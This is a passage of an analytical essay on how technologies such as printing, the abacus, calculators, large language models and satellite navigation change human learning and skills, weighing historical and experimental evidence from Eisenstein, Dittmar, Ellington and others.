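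The changes in practices go much further. Athens put up laws for the public to read in 594 or 593 BC, and by the early fifth century its citizens could banish a man if 6,000 of them wrote his name on pieces of pottery. Guests at a Vai funeral bring gifts that the family must one day repay, and someone who knows the script records who gave what. Changes like these also affect people who can't read. Most of the Tiv who disputed the British officials' genealogies had never learned to write, but once the officials had a written list, the Tiv had to argue against it.

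## Printing

Before about 1450, scribes copied Europe's books by hand, and a single Bible could take one man a year. Then Johannes Gutenberg, a goldsmith in Mainz, Germany, found a way to cast metal letters that a printer could set into a page, ink, and rearrange for the next page. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports that by 1500 at least 205 European cities had a press and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) puts the number of books printed by then at nearly eight million, while *What is an Incunabulum* (Fourie) puts it at about twenty million. Even the lower figure may be more than scribes had produced in the previous thousand years.

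### Eisenstein's argument

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein complained that other historians agreed printing had great consequences but stopped short of saying what they were. She tried to identify those consequences among the Latin-reading scholars of Western Europe, and argued that printing was one of the causes of both the Protestant Reformation and modern science. Her argument relies mainly on the wider circulation, standardization and preservation of texts that printing made possible.

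The simplest effect of printing was wider circulation. A scholar who had once travelled from library to library could now buy several books and compare them at one desk, and an astronomer could see where the ancient authorities contradicted each other. In religion, cheap copies took arguments to people their authors would never meet. Luther's thirty publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Eisenstein thought that print also allowed people to give "silent adherence" to causes that had no advocate in their own parish.

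Printing made mistakes easier to notice and correct. A scribe who copies a faulty manuscript passes on its errors and adds new ones, so the text drifts further from the original with each copying. A printer makes the same mistake in every copy, so readers are more likely to notice it and the next edition can correct it. *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe*, a University of Oregon course page, gives the example of the "Wicked Bible" of 1631, whose printers left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. Standard copies also let scholars in different countries discuss the same map or diagram by letter.

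Eisenstein called the lasting quality of printed texts "typographical fixity". In a passage on the website A Working Library, she describes it as "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning". Sixteenth-century scholars reproduced the achievements of the ancient Greeks and then quickly surpassed them. Their successors could correct and extend these printed works, whereas earlier generations had spent their time recovering scattered fragments. Fixity also helped religious dissenters, because the authorities could not hunt down every copy of a pamphlet.

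Eisenstein's account of printing, like Goody and Watt's thesis about writing, is a theory of how criticism accumulates. She did not think printing worked alone. She said she disliked single-cause explanations, and in her title she called the press "an agent" of change, not "the agent".

### How reliable were early printed books?

In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), the historian Adrian Johns disputed the idea of fixity, that print by its nature makes texts stable. *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (Williams, 2004) describes the dispute that followed. Johns thought that people had to make print reliable, and that Eisenstein had treated reliability as a property of print itself. He argued that preservation depends on how people use printing, and that it is "not printing per se that possesses preservative power".

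There is plenty of evidence that early printed books were less uniform than the theory requires. Printers often corrected a page while the press was running and bound corrected and uncorrected sheets together, so copies of one edition could differ. Dittmar cites a computer analysis that found hundreds of versions of each letter in a papal decree Gutenberg printed in 1456. Pirates reprinted other people's books, and publishers began to put their names on title pages partly to stop them. In *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, a World Economic Forum interview, the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis says that people at first trusted those they knew and did not trust print at all, because anybody could print a pamphlet.

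Johns's best-known case is the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, whom Eisenstein had used to illustrate fixity. Johns described how Brahe struggled to control what went into his books and where they went, although he ran his own press. If the press itself had produced fixity, Brahe should have had little to worry about. Johns therefore wanted historians to study the occasions when printing failed to fix texts as well as those when it succeeded.

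Eisenstein replied in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. She found that she and Johns agreed more than reviewers had suggested, but accused him of skipping centuries by grouping the first print shops with nineteenth-century industrial printing. She also insisted that a major change has consequences whether or not anyone pays attention to them. Johns answered that he too considered the beginning of print culture one of the most important episodes in Western history, and that he meant to supplement her book, not replace it.

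Johns is persuasive about trust. A reader in 1600 could not tell from the type whether a book was accurate, and had to rely on what people said of its printer and author. But Johns compares printed books with perfect copies, while Eisenstein compared them with manuscripts. An edition of a thousand copies with a few variant pages is still far more uniform than a thousand manuscript copies of the same text. Qadri and colleagues count identical copies as a structural consequence of the press. The copies were only nearly identical, and printers made errors of their own, but the claim needs only a small correction.

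### Cities with presses and cities without

Neither historian could show what would have happened to a place that had no press. Economists have tried to do this by comparing cities. The comparison is difficult because printers looked for a backer and for people who would buy books, so they tended to settle in large towns, which may have differed from other towns in many ways.

Dittmar's solution depends on how the technology spread. Almost all the early printers were Germans, and most had trained with Gutenberg or his partners, or with somebody who had. Type was cast from an alloy of lead, tin and antimony whose proportions were a trade secret, and the first known published instructions date from 1540. As a result, the farther a city was from Mainz, the less likely it was to have a press by 1500. If distance from Mainz affects a city's growth only by changing its chance of getting a press,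 then any faster growth after 1500 in cities nearer Mainz must be due to their presses. Economists call distance, used in this way, an instrumental variable.

Dittmar could not prove the assumption but looked for signs that it was false. Cities near Mainz had not grown significantly faster between 1400 and 1500, before most presses could have had much effect. They were no larger in 1500 and no more likely to have had a university in 1450. Dittmar found no significant effect when repeating the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg.

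A simple comparison that controls for factors such as size, rivers and political status indicates that an early press made a city about 21 per cent larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been. The estimate based on distance to Mainz is about 78 per cent, but so imprecise that it barely excludes zero. Dittmar had no income data for most cities and used population as a sign of prosperity, since people moved to towns that offered good wages.

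The growth was mostly in seaports. Dittmar found no statistically significant effect of early presses in cities without a port. The port sample is small, with 16 cities that had early presses and 29 that did not. Ports were somewhat less likely than other cities to get a press, which counts against the idea that printers simply followed trade. Dittmar attributes the growth to the handbooks of arithmetic, bookkeeping and currency exchange that printers sold, which were most profitable to merchants with access to cheap sea transport. If so, the press raised growth only where merchants could use what it printed, which makes it unlikely that the machine produced growth by itself.

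Rubin used the same instrument to test whether presses helped spread Protestantism. In the raw data, cities with presses were less likely to become Protestant than cities without, in large part because printers preferred larger cities, which were less likely to convert. When Rubin controlled for population and for whether a city governed itself, the estimated effect of a press became positive but was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Using distance from Mainz as the instrument, Rubin estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. Rubin also accounted for each city's distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught, and Zurich, where the reformer Huldrych Zwingli preached.

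The large figures therefore depend on using distance from Mainz as the instrument, which is awkward because Mainz lay in the Holy Roman Empire, the group of mainly German states where most of the religious variation occurred. Rubin allowed for differences between countries and between regions of the Empire, but a city's distance from Mainz may still be related to its politics. Other evidence also links printing to the Reformation but is not conclusive. Of the leading German-speaking printing centres of the 1470s, 70 per cent had adopted the Reformation by 1530, compared with 33 per cent of all German-speaking cities. But Cologne, one of the most productive of these centres, stayed Catholic and had begun to censor books as early as 1487.

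Historians had argued about this long before economists did. A. G. Dickens called Lutheranism "from the first a child of the printed book". Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, in their history of the book, called a similar claim "ridiculous". Rubin's account of how it worked is modest enough to be compatible with either view. Pamphlets of about eight pages were cheap and easy to hide, and people read them aloud to those who could not read. The pamphlets had most of their influence through preachers, who already had pulpits and could put Luther's case to a whole town.

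Across Europe, presses seem to have helped the Reformation where preachers and city councils wanted it and rulers could not or would not stop it. By Dittmar's count, Italy had 56 cities with early presses and Germany 40, yet Italy stayed Catholic. England had three and Denmark two, and both became Protestant, England largely because Henry VIII broke with Rome for political reasons. Pettegree and Hall, in *The Reformation and the Book*, also doubt that Germany in Luther's first years is a safe model for the rest of Europe.

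### Schools and witch trials

Protestantism also affected reading. Luther wanted every Christian to read the Bible, so he demanded that every town have a school for boys and a school for girls. Becker and Woessmann, in *Was Weber Wrong* (2009), tested for this effect using the Prussian census of 1871, the first there to record whether people could read and write. Across 452 counties, the literacy rate was on average 8 percentage points higher in an entirely Protestant county than in an entirely Catholic one, and the overall average was 87.5 per cent.

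Places that already valued schooling might have been quicker to become Protestant. To deal with this, Becker and Woessmann used distance from Wittenberg as their instrument, reasoning that Luther's teaching spread outwards from there in rough circles. They found that this distance was unrelated to where schools, universities and monasteries had stood before 1517. They concluded that Protestantism did raise literacy, and that the difference in literacy could account for nearly all of the economic advantage of Protestant counties. This challenged the sociologist Max Weber's view that the advantage came from a Protestant work ethic.

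Rubin points out that Wittenberg is only about 250 miles from Mainz, so a county's distance from one partly reflects its distance from the other, and some of what looks like an effect of Protestantism may be an effect of printing. But among cities with presses, Protestant ones opened significantly more German-language schools than Catholic ones, so Protestantism mattered even where everyone had access to a printer. Rubin also notes that Davide Cantoni, who studied a broader set of German territories, found little sign that Protestantism increased education. Cantoni's data left out the countryside, however, and Becker and Woessmann likewise find no clear link between Protestantism and development when they look only at cities.

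Printing spread persecution in much the same way. In 1487 a Dominican friar, Heinrich Kramer, published the *Malleus maleficarum*, a handbook for witch-hunters. Theologians had already developed the theory that witches were part of a conspiracy with the devil, but few people outside the clergy knew it. Kramer combined the theory with advice to town magistrates on investigating and trying suspects, including the use of torture and hearsay. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

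Sociologists have compared 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, about a quarter of which held at least one witch trial. A city was more likely to begin trials when printers had recently published the *Malleus* nearby, and when neighbouring cities had recently tried witches. These comparisons account for bad weather, religious warfare, trade links and how far a city governed itself. They have no equivalent of distance from Mainz, however, so perhaps printers published the book where people were already worried about witches. Still, the number of cities with trials rose faster after such handbooks appeared, which fits an effect of print.

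Eisenstein's account of science implies that standard, lasting texts help people correct errors. But these texts are also available to people who want to use them without correcting them. The *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for prosecuting witches, went through 28 editions, and later handbooks borrowed from it. Its readers had as much opportunity to criticise it as astronomers had to criticise Ptolemy, but the magistrates who acted on it had little reason to.

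### East Asia and the Ottoman Empire

The history of printing in East Asia suggests that the properties of print did not determine its effects on their own. Chinese printers were carving whole pages into wooden blocks by the ninth century, and Boston University's *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), a set of lecture slides, dates movable type in China to around 1000 CE. Korean printers were using metal type by 1377, some seventy years before Gutenberg. Printing did not divide a church there or produce a European-style scientific revolution. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), the Chinese government printed authorised editions of the Confucian classics, which candidates for official posts had to master. These standard copies helped to maintain an official body of learning.

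Written Chinese needs thousands of characters, which makes a full set of type expensive, so most Chinese printers went on carving blocks. A determinist could reply that this difference in technology explains why movable type did not transform Chinese publishing, and it may. But it does not support the argument from fixity, because a carved block also produces near-identical copies. If anything, woodblocks preserved texts better, since a printer could store a block and print the same page again decades later, while a European printer usually took the type apart after a run and had to set it afresh for a new edition.

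Jewish printers were producing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century, but Ottoman Muslims had no press of their own for books in Arabic script until Ibrahim Müteferrika obtained the sultan's permission in 1727. His first book appeared in 1729, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, and he published fewer than twenty titles in his lifetime. Historians have attributed this delay to the opposition of scribes and religious scholars, the expense of type for a script with joined letters, and a shortage of buyers. There is little evidence for the often-repeated story that earlier sultans had banned printing on pain of death.

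Whichever explanation is right, the press needed customers to spread, and in this case it also needed permission. It is much harder to say what was lost through the delay, because the Ottoman Empire differed from Western Europe in so many other respects, and no one has found a comparison there as convenient as the one between European cities at different distances from Mainz.

### Did print change how people think?

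William Benzon, who writes the blog New Savanna, makes a different objection to Eisenstein's kind of argument. In *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023), a response to commentators who compare AI with the press, he argues that printing spread ideas but did not produce them. In a later post, he reasons that printed and handwritten pages both consist of letters in rows on a flat surface, so a reader can do nothing with a printed page that was impossible with a handwritten one.

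Benzon himself proposes that modern science came from arithmetic with Arabic numerals, which reached Europe early in the thirteenth century. He and David Hays argued this in a 1990 essay, following a suggestion by Havelock, who is better known for his claims about the alphabet. With the new numerals, anyone who followed the rules correctly got the same answer. Numbers therefore came to seem like a world of objects with their own laws, independent of the person calculating. Europeans who were also building machines with coordinated moving parts could then imagine the universe as a great machine. Benzon and Hays note that the Chinese had mechanical clocks in the eleventh century but never developed the idea of a clockwork universe.

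Benzon is right about a single reader with a single page. Anyone who could read a manuscript could read print without learning a new skill, and even the cleverer layouts existed before print. Scholars admire the London Bible of 1657, which printed the text in nine languages side by side, but the theologian Origen had set six versions of the Hebrew scriptures in parallel columns by hand in the third century. The *Malleus* also fits his account, since print spread a theory that already existed.

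What people can do with books also depends on whether they can get them. Thomas Platter, born in 1499, recalled a school where nine teachers lectured in one room at the same hour and nobody owned a printed book. The teachers had to dictate each text before they could explain it, and the pupils carried home thick bundles of notes. Platter later worked as a rope-maker in Zurich to pay for books, and taught himself Greek and Hebrew from them. Manuscripts would have served just as well, but a rope-maker could not have afforded them. Cheaper books gave more people the chance to learn to read and to gain the mental skills that reading brings. Print could therefore change a population's abilities without creating any that medieval scribes lacked.

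The arithmetic Benzon describes also needed the press. The first known printed mathematics textbook, the *Treviso Arithmetic*, came out in 1478, about 250 years after the numerals arrived. Its author wrote it for young people who hoped to go into trade. Printers produced hundreds of different commercial handbooks between 1480 and 1550, some with tables of loan interest.

Benzon and Hays support their larger claim, that arithmetic supplied the idea behind modern science, with a plausible story and one comparison with China. Their story has the same weakness as the literacy thesis, because several things changed in Europe at once and no similar society changed only its arithmetic. It gives good reason to doubt that printing was enough, but no reason to prefer arithmetic to printing as the decisive cause.

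### How long the effects took

Few of the effects that people attribute to the press appeared quickly, and those few were the most directly tied to the machine. The table shows when each effect appeared and whether it was structural or contingent.

| Effect | When it appeared | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical copies | From the first editions | Structural |
| Cheaper books | Within fifty years | Largely structural |
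| Readers' trust in printed texts | Over generations | Contingent on printers, authors and institutions |
| Faster city growth | Mostly 1500–1600 | Contingent, strongest in ports |
| Spread of Protestantism | By 1530, about eighty years after Gutenberg and thirteen after Luther's theses | Contingent on preachers, councils and rulers |
| More cities holding witch trials | Over the two centuries after 1487 | Contingent on magistrates |
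| Higher literacy among Protestants | Measurable in Prussia in 1871 | Contingent on schools |

Printing seems to have helped standardise languages, but it is hard to say how much of the change it caused. No European language had fixed spelling before the sixteenth century, and printers who sold one edition across a wide area had a reason to reduce local differences. By the end of that century Dutch, once part of a continuous range of dialects that ran into German, was a distinct literary language. In Germany, however, much of the change came from rivalry between the churches, which weakened the Catholic Church's influence over which language printers used and increased the supply of books in German. Until then printers had done well with Latin, the language of 72 per cent of the books they produced before 1501.

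Competition between printers varied partly by accident, so cities that began with similar presses could end up with different book trades. In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar followed more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600. When the owner of a firm died early, new firms entered the local trade, and competition stayed higher long afterwards.

The newspaper, Montaigne's essays and Cervantes's *Don Quixote* all came about 150 years after Gutenberg. Printing technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800, so better machines do not explain the delay. Writers, printers and readers needed that time to work out what else they could do with the press.

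## Calculation aids, from the abacus to the pocket calculator

The arithmetic books that early printers sold to merchants taught people to calculate with pen and paper. Until then, most Europeans who did long sums moved counters on a marked board, which worked on the same principle as the abacus. People later used logarithm tables, hired human computers and bought electronic calculators, each of which took over a different part of the work.

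### Beads, paper and tables

An abacus shows a number by the position of its beads. On the soroban, the Japanese abacus, each column is a decimal place, with four beads worth one each and a fifth bead worth five. The beads hold the running total while the user does the adding, through finger movements that become automatic with practice. Each step replaces the previous total, so the user cannot look back over the calculation to find a mistake.

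Written arithmetic with Hindu-Arabic numerals leaves a record that anyone can check. To multiply 37 by 48 on paper, a person works out that 8 × 37 is 296 and 40 × 37 is 1,480, writes one result under the other, and adds them to get 1,776. The person still has to know that seven eights are fifty-six. Paper and abacus beads both reduce how much people have to remember while calculating, but people still do the arithmetic themselves.

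Logarithm tables took over some of the arithmetic too. John Napier, a Scottish landowner, published the first in 1614, and the English mathematician Henry Briggs soon produced tables in base 10. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Multiplying powers of 10 means adding the exponents, as in 10² × 10³ = 10⁵. So log(ab) = log a + log b, and anyone with a table can turn a multiplication into an addition. For 37 × 48 the work goes like this:

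1. The person decides that the problem calls for multiplying 37 by 48.
2. The person looks up 3.7 and 4.8, and the table gives 0.5682 and 0.6812.
3. Both numbers lie between 10 and 100, so the person puts a 1 in front of each logarithm, making 1.5682 and 1.6812.
4. The person adds them to get 3.2494.
5. The person finds 0.2494 in the body of the table, next to 1.776.
6. The 3 stands for 10³, so the person multiplies 1.776 by 1,000 and gets 1,776.

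The table supplies the numbers in steps 2 and 5, and the person does everything else. For two-digit numbers this is hardly quicker than multiplying on paper. It saves a great deal of work with the long numbers that astronomers and navigators used, though the answer is less precise. The exact product of 3,712 and 4,839 is 17,962,368, but a four-figure table gives about 17,960,000.

A slip in step 3 or step 6 makes the answer ten times too large or too small, so users had to keep a rough estimate of the answer in mind. A calculator places the decimal point itself, so its users don't need that estimate.

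### Computers who were people

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who did sums for a living. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the production of enormous new mathematical tables by dividing the staff into three groups. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a small group of skilled calculators turned the formulas into numerical instructions, and several dozen people, most of whom knew little mathematics, only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage later cited this arrangement when explaining why a machine could do the adding.

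Electronic computers ended the occupation of human computer. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2025) sorts tools by what they do to human mental work. The abacus counts as enhancement, while the digital computer's effect on human computers counts as displacement, which Guest considers harmful and deskilling. A calculator counts as replacement, which is neutral, when used by an adult who can already do arithmetic, but mostly as displacement when given to a child who has not yet learned to add.

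Guest arrived at these labels by analysis, without measuring anyone's skills. The label for the human computers fits the occupation better than it fits every person in it. Dorothy Vaughan, who led a group of computers at the American aeronautics laboratory that became part of NASA, learned to program the new machines and taught others. The practice and its way of training newcomers disappeared, but some of its members found new uses for their knowledge of numerical methods.

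### An abacus without the beads

Children in India, China, Japan and Singapore still learn the abacus, and many go on to mental abacus, a technique in which they picture the device and move imaginary beads. Experts can compete with electronic calculators for speed. Moving their hands disrupts their calculation, but talking has little effect on it. Untrained college students, by contrast, do arithmetic much worse while talking, so abacus practice seems to give experts a different way of calculating.

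People who choose to learn the abacus may be unusually good at arithmetic or unusually keen. *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial that avoided this problem, run at a charitable school in Vadodara, India, where most families earned less than $2,000 a year. The trial followed 204 children, aged five to seven at the start, for three years. Half had three extra hours of abacus lessons a week, first with real beads and then increasingly without them. The other half spent that time on extra work from standard mathematics textbooks.

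Barner and colleagues report the results as effect sizes, so that readers can compare tests with different scoring. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a lead of 6 points is an effect size of 0.6. If scores also follow a bell curve, the average member of the leading group does better than about 73 per cent of the other group.

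After three years the abacus group led by 0.60 on a basic arithmetic test that the researchers had written for this age group. It led by 0.28 on a test of place value and by 0.24 and 0.13 on two standardised tests. The abacus group had, by chance, started ahead on two of the four tests. When Barner and colleagues compared how much each child improved, the abacus children still gained more on the arithmetic test and on one of the standardised tests. They advise caution about the size of the gain until someone repeats the trial.

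Abacus training did not improve general abilities. At the end of the study, the groups scored about the same on abstract reasoning, mentally rotating shapes, and spatial working memory, the ability to hold locations in mind for a few seconds. The abacus group had a small lead in verbal working memory, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero and had appeared in the first year, before the children began the mental part of the training. Children who started with better spatial memory improved the most in arithmetic from using the abacus, while those with weaker spatial memory did about as well as the textbook group.

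Others are more optimistic about wider benefits. *A Review of the Effects of Abacus Training on Cognitive Functions* (Wang, 2020) concludes that training could improve working memory as well as mathematics. In *Visuospatial working memory of abacus trained and untrained children*, children trained for four months became much better than untrained ones at recalling strings of digits. But the trained children had learned to picture digits as beads, so they may have acquired a trick for remembering numbers rather than a larger memory. Reasoning scores rose in both groups. A later one-year trial in an American public school also found no gain in spatial memory, and none in arithmetic. Only about a fifth of its first-graders could read a multi-digit abacus by the end, so a year may be too short.

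The Indian children could do the extra arithmetic without an abacus, so their gain was an effect *of* the tool in Salomon and colleagues' sense. The gain was as specific as the Vai letter-writers' skill at explaining things.

### Calculators in the classroom

A pocket calculator does all the steps of a sum that an abacus user does by hand. The first hand-held electronic calculators came in the late 1960s. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) reports that a basic model still cost nearly $50 in 1974, but that within a few years almost every American home had one.

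A survey in the mid-1970s found that 72 per cent of respondents, mainly teachers and mathematicians, opposed giving calculators to seventh-graders, according to *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator*, an opinion piece in Scientific American. One professor asked of such pupils, "What do they do when the battery runs out?"

By the early 1980s, researchers had done enough small experiments on how calculator use affects students' unaided performance to justify a meta-analysis, which averages effect sizes across many studies. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, pooled 529 effects from 79 research reports, and published the findings with Donald Dessart in 1986. In nearly every grade, the average student who used a calculator alongside ordinary lessons improved at arithmetic and problem solving with pencil and paper. Calculator users also had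 a better attitude to mathematics and more confidence in their ability.

Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten, was the exception. Sustained calculator use in that year appeared to damage basic skills. Schools commonly teach long multiplication and division at about that age, so calculators may have replaced practice when children most needed it. The result may also be due to chance, since an analysis that tests many grades and skills separately will probably produce an odd result somewhere. The meta-analysis cannot show which explanation is correct.

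Ellington repeated the exercise with 307 effects from 53 studies dated 1984 to 2000, and published a version covering 54 studies in 2003. Like Hembree, Ellington separated studies in which students could use calculators on the test from those in which they could not. The table gives average effects from the 2000 analysis. A positive number means that students who had learned with calculators did better, and "n.s." (not significant) marks an average that is not significantly different from zero.

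| What the test measured | Calculator in the test | No calculator in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, low-ability students | +0.51 | +0.30 |
| Computation, mixed-ability students | +0.32 | +0.08 (n.s.) |
| Understanding of concepts | +0.16 (mixed ability) | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| Problem solving | +0.20 (grades 6–12) | +0.12 |
| Computation, graphing calculators only | +0.09 (n.s.) | −0.27 |
| Understanding of concepts, graphing calculators only | +0.48 | +0.03 (n.s.) |

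Part of any lead in computation in the middle column comes from the calculators themselves, since the comparison students had none. The results in the right-hand column bear on the professor's question, and they are mostly reassuring. Students who had learned with calculators usually did about as well without them as the other students did, and sometimes better.

There were two signs of harm. Students who had used graphing calculators, which plot functions on a small screen, did worse at computation without them, but Ellington calculated that two unpublished studies with no effect would be enough to make this result non-significant. The average effect on high-ability students' unaided computation was also negative, but results varied too much between studies for Ellington to draw a conclusion.

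Most of these tests came straight after the teaching, however. Very few researchers measured retention (how much students could still do after an interval) or transfer (whether they could use a skill in another area of mathematics), and only 16 effects in Ellington's analysis concern either. Only four of the 16 concern unaided skill after a delay, and all four were negative, with an average of −0.14. That average is not statistically significant, so it does not prove a loss, but the meta-analysis gives almost no reassurance about the effects of calculators over years. Ellington also found no usable data on estimation, the skill that logarithm tables had required.

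Another limit of the comparison is that in nearly all these studies both groups had the same ordinary lessons, including pencil-and-paper methods, and one group also used calculators. The results therefore show that calculators do little harm to children who are also learning to calculate without them, but not what would happen if schools stopped teaching written arithmetic.

A few schools tried something close to that. Foxman and Duffin (1997), in *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, describe an English project that began in 1986 and gave children calculators to explore from the age of six, without teaching them the standard written methods. Pupils met decimals and negative numbers much earlier than usual, and their mental arithmetic developed alongside their use of the calculator. Duffin was the project's evaluator, and it had no control groups, but a similar Australian project with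 control groups produced very similar results. In both projects, the schools had agreed to take part and teachers received a great deal of support. Foxman and Duffin concluded that children can become good with numbers either by learning mental arithmetic before they get calculators or by learning both together, and that Britain had tried neither on a wide scale.

### What schools and examiners changed

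Official support for calculators ran ahead of their use in classrooms. In 1980 the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) recommended that mathematics programmes take full advantage of calculators "at all grade levels", as *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986) reports. Two years later, by Ellington's account, fewer than a fifth of elementary teachers let pupils use them in mathematics lessons. A study of 19 countries at the start of the 1980s found that calculators had had a negligible influence on teaching. In 1992 one British writer called them "a failed revolution", meaning that the revolution had not happened.

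In England, examinations adopted calculators faster than lessons did. By 1978, most boards allowed them in at least some mathematics papers for sixteen-year-olds. In 1982 the Cockcroft Committee, a government inquiry into mathematics teaching, asked the boards to let every candidate have one by 1985, and expected calculators to replace logarithm tables. Calculators did replace them, and a skill that generations of pupils had practised went out of use. Few people count this as a loss, since looking up logarithms was only a way of calculating products and powers.

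Official opinion later turned back against calculators for arithmetic. By 1997 England had withdrawn them from some papers in its national tests and examinations, and a proposal in California would have banned them from elementary schools. A contributor to an NCTM publication proposed instead that all children have calculators from kindergarten and do much more mental arithmetic in place of written arithmetic. The SAT, the American college entrance test, first allowed calculators in 1994, introduced a section without them in 2016, and dropped that section when it moved from paper to computers in 2023 and 2024.

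Both sides looked to international comparisons for support but found little. In a 1991 study, Switzerland and Korea scored well and kept calculators out of lessons until late in secondary school, while England and the United States allowed them freely and scored poorly on number. But France and the Soviet Union also scored well, and neither banned them. England's number scores were already low in 1981, before calculators were common in its schools. They fell further between 1982 and 1987, as calculators spread, but scores in probability and statistics rose, so pupils may have been spending their time on different topics.

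The content of secondary school mathematics did change. In the later 1990s, American textbooks began to include problems that required a graphing calculator. Examiners had to decide how to handle questions that a calculator could answer immediately. Some wrote questions on which a calculator gave no advantage, and others set separate papers with and without one. These choices did not follow from the technology itself, and they determined what students still had to be able to do without a calculator.

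### "A calculator for words"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words". He has also said that schools adapted to calculators and "changed what we tested for in math class", and that AI is a more extreme version of the same thing. An opinion piece in Scientific American treats the success of calculators as a blueprint for bringing generative AI into every subject.

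The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, objects that a calculator always gives one correct answer to 888 ÷ 8 and never invents facts or tries to persuade anyone. Language models also favour mainstream English, and people use them as companions and therapists as well as for work. Some of her other points, such as the low pay of workers who filtered ChatGPT's training material and the water that data centres need, are good reasons not to call AI harmless, but they don't affect whether a student who uses it will learn to write.

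In *The calculator analogy*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) focus on learning and divide the use of a tool into three stages. In the input stage, someone frames the problem and decides what to give the tool. In the transformation stage, the tool turns this into a result. In the output stage, someone interprets and checks the result. Voinea and colleagues argue that students learn only if they keep some responsibility for at least one of these stages.

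When friends split a restaurant bill, a calculator can quickly add and divide the numbers. It cannot determine which numbers to add, what counts as the total, or why the problem calls for division and not subtraction. Someone must also interpret the answer, recognizing that 23.333 is the amount each friend owes and needs rounding up. De Prony's mathematicians also set up the problems and interpreted the results themselves, and handed the adding and subtracting to others.

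An LLM can do all three. Given a photograph of the bill and a note of who ate what, it can pick out the relevant figures, do the sums, and write a message telling each friend what to pay. For an essay, it can suggest the question, develop the argument and write a conclusion that seems finished. Voinea and colleagues add that fluent text makes people more inclined to accept it as it stands, and that an LLM can be wrong even when the request is clear, so users have more checking to do. Better models will make fewer mistakes, which narrows this last difference but also gives students less reason to check.

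Before LLMs, a student could already hand over a whole task by copying from a friend or paying somebody to write the essay. Voinea and colleagues accept that people could also outsource the framing of a problem, though not to a calculator. Now a single tool, the LLM, does all of this at any hour and at little or no cost.

### Is the difference in the tool or in the teaching?

Voinea and colleagues read the calculator studies as evidence that teaching matters more than the device. They point to especially large gains where teachers used a curriculum designed around calculators. In Ellington's analysis, these studies have a high average effect on problem solving, 0.71, but that average comes from seven results. The students who had the special curriculum also had calculators, and the comparison group had neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. A fair test would need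 four groups, with and without calculators under each kind of teaching.

The way the three stages depend on the task supports their view better. If a teacher hands out a worksheet of bare sums such as 37 × 48, the problems are already framed and the answers need no interpretation, so a child with a calculator can finish the sheet without doing any mathematics. The same child with the same calculator has to think about the restaurant bill. A calculator therefore takes over one stage or a whole task depending on what the teacher sets, which is why Guest can class the same device as neutral for an adult and harmful for a young child.

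Teachers can also restrict what students hand to an LLM. Voinea and colleagues compare two versions of an essay assignment. In one, the teacher sets 1,500 words, says nothing about AI, and gives marks for structure and fluency, so a lightly edited LLM essay can score well. In the other, students may use the LLM only to explore ideas. They keep a log explaining their choice of angle, write key sections in their own words, check at least one claim or source, and discuss the essay afterwards. Voinea and colleagues did not test this proposal on students.

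A teacher who set the restaurant bill problem in 1980 did not need a rule against letting the calculator frame it, because no calculator could. An LLM can, so whether students frame the problem themselves depends on the assignment, on supervision, and on whether they keep to the rules at home. Voinea and colleagues suggest a "study mode" that gives hints instead of full answers, but a student who wants the answer can open another chatbot.

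The calculator's good record in schools is weak evidence about LLMs because a calculator can't work out which sum to do. Finding out how LLMs affect students requires experiments on AI itself. Altman's remedy of changing the test also depended on the calculator's limit. Examiners who allowed calculators could move from sums to word problems, which candidates still had to turn into sums themselves. Examiners who allow LLMs can't rely on word problems in the same way. One solution is the two-part test that Peh and colleagues give job candidates, who work first with the AI and then without it.

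## Satellite navigation and web search

Satellite navigation and web search now do much of the work of finding the way and remembering facts, and psychologists have tried to test whether people who use them get worse at doing it themselves. Schools examine arithmetic, so marks would have fallen if calculators had weakened it, but hardly anyone is examined in finding their way or in remembering facts they could look up. For navigation, the best place to start is with people who do have to pass an examination in it.

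### What practice builds

To drive a licensed London taxi, a trainee must learn roughly 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station and thousands of places of interest. Learning this material, known as "the Knowledge", usually takes three to four years. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, followed 79 men who were beginning the training and 31 men who were not. They tested everyone's memory and scanned their brains at the start. Three to four years later, they repeated the tests and scans with 39 trainees who had qualified, 20 who had not, and all 31 of the others.

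At the start, the men who would later qualify did not differ from the others on the tests or scans. By the end, every man who qualified had more grey matter in the back of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. The scans showed no significant change in the trainees who failed to qualify or in the comparison group. Both groups of trainees had become better than the comparison group at judging which London landmarks were close together.

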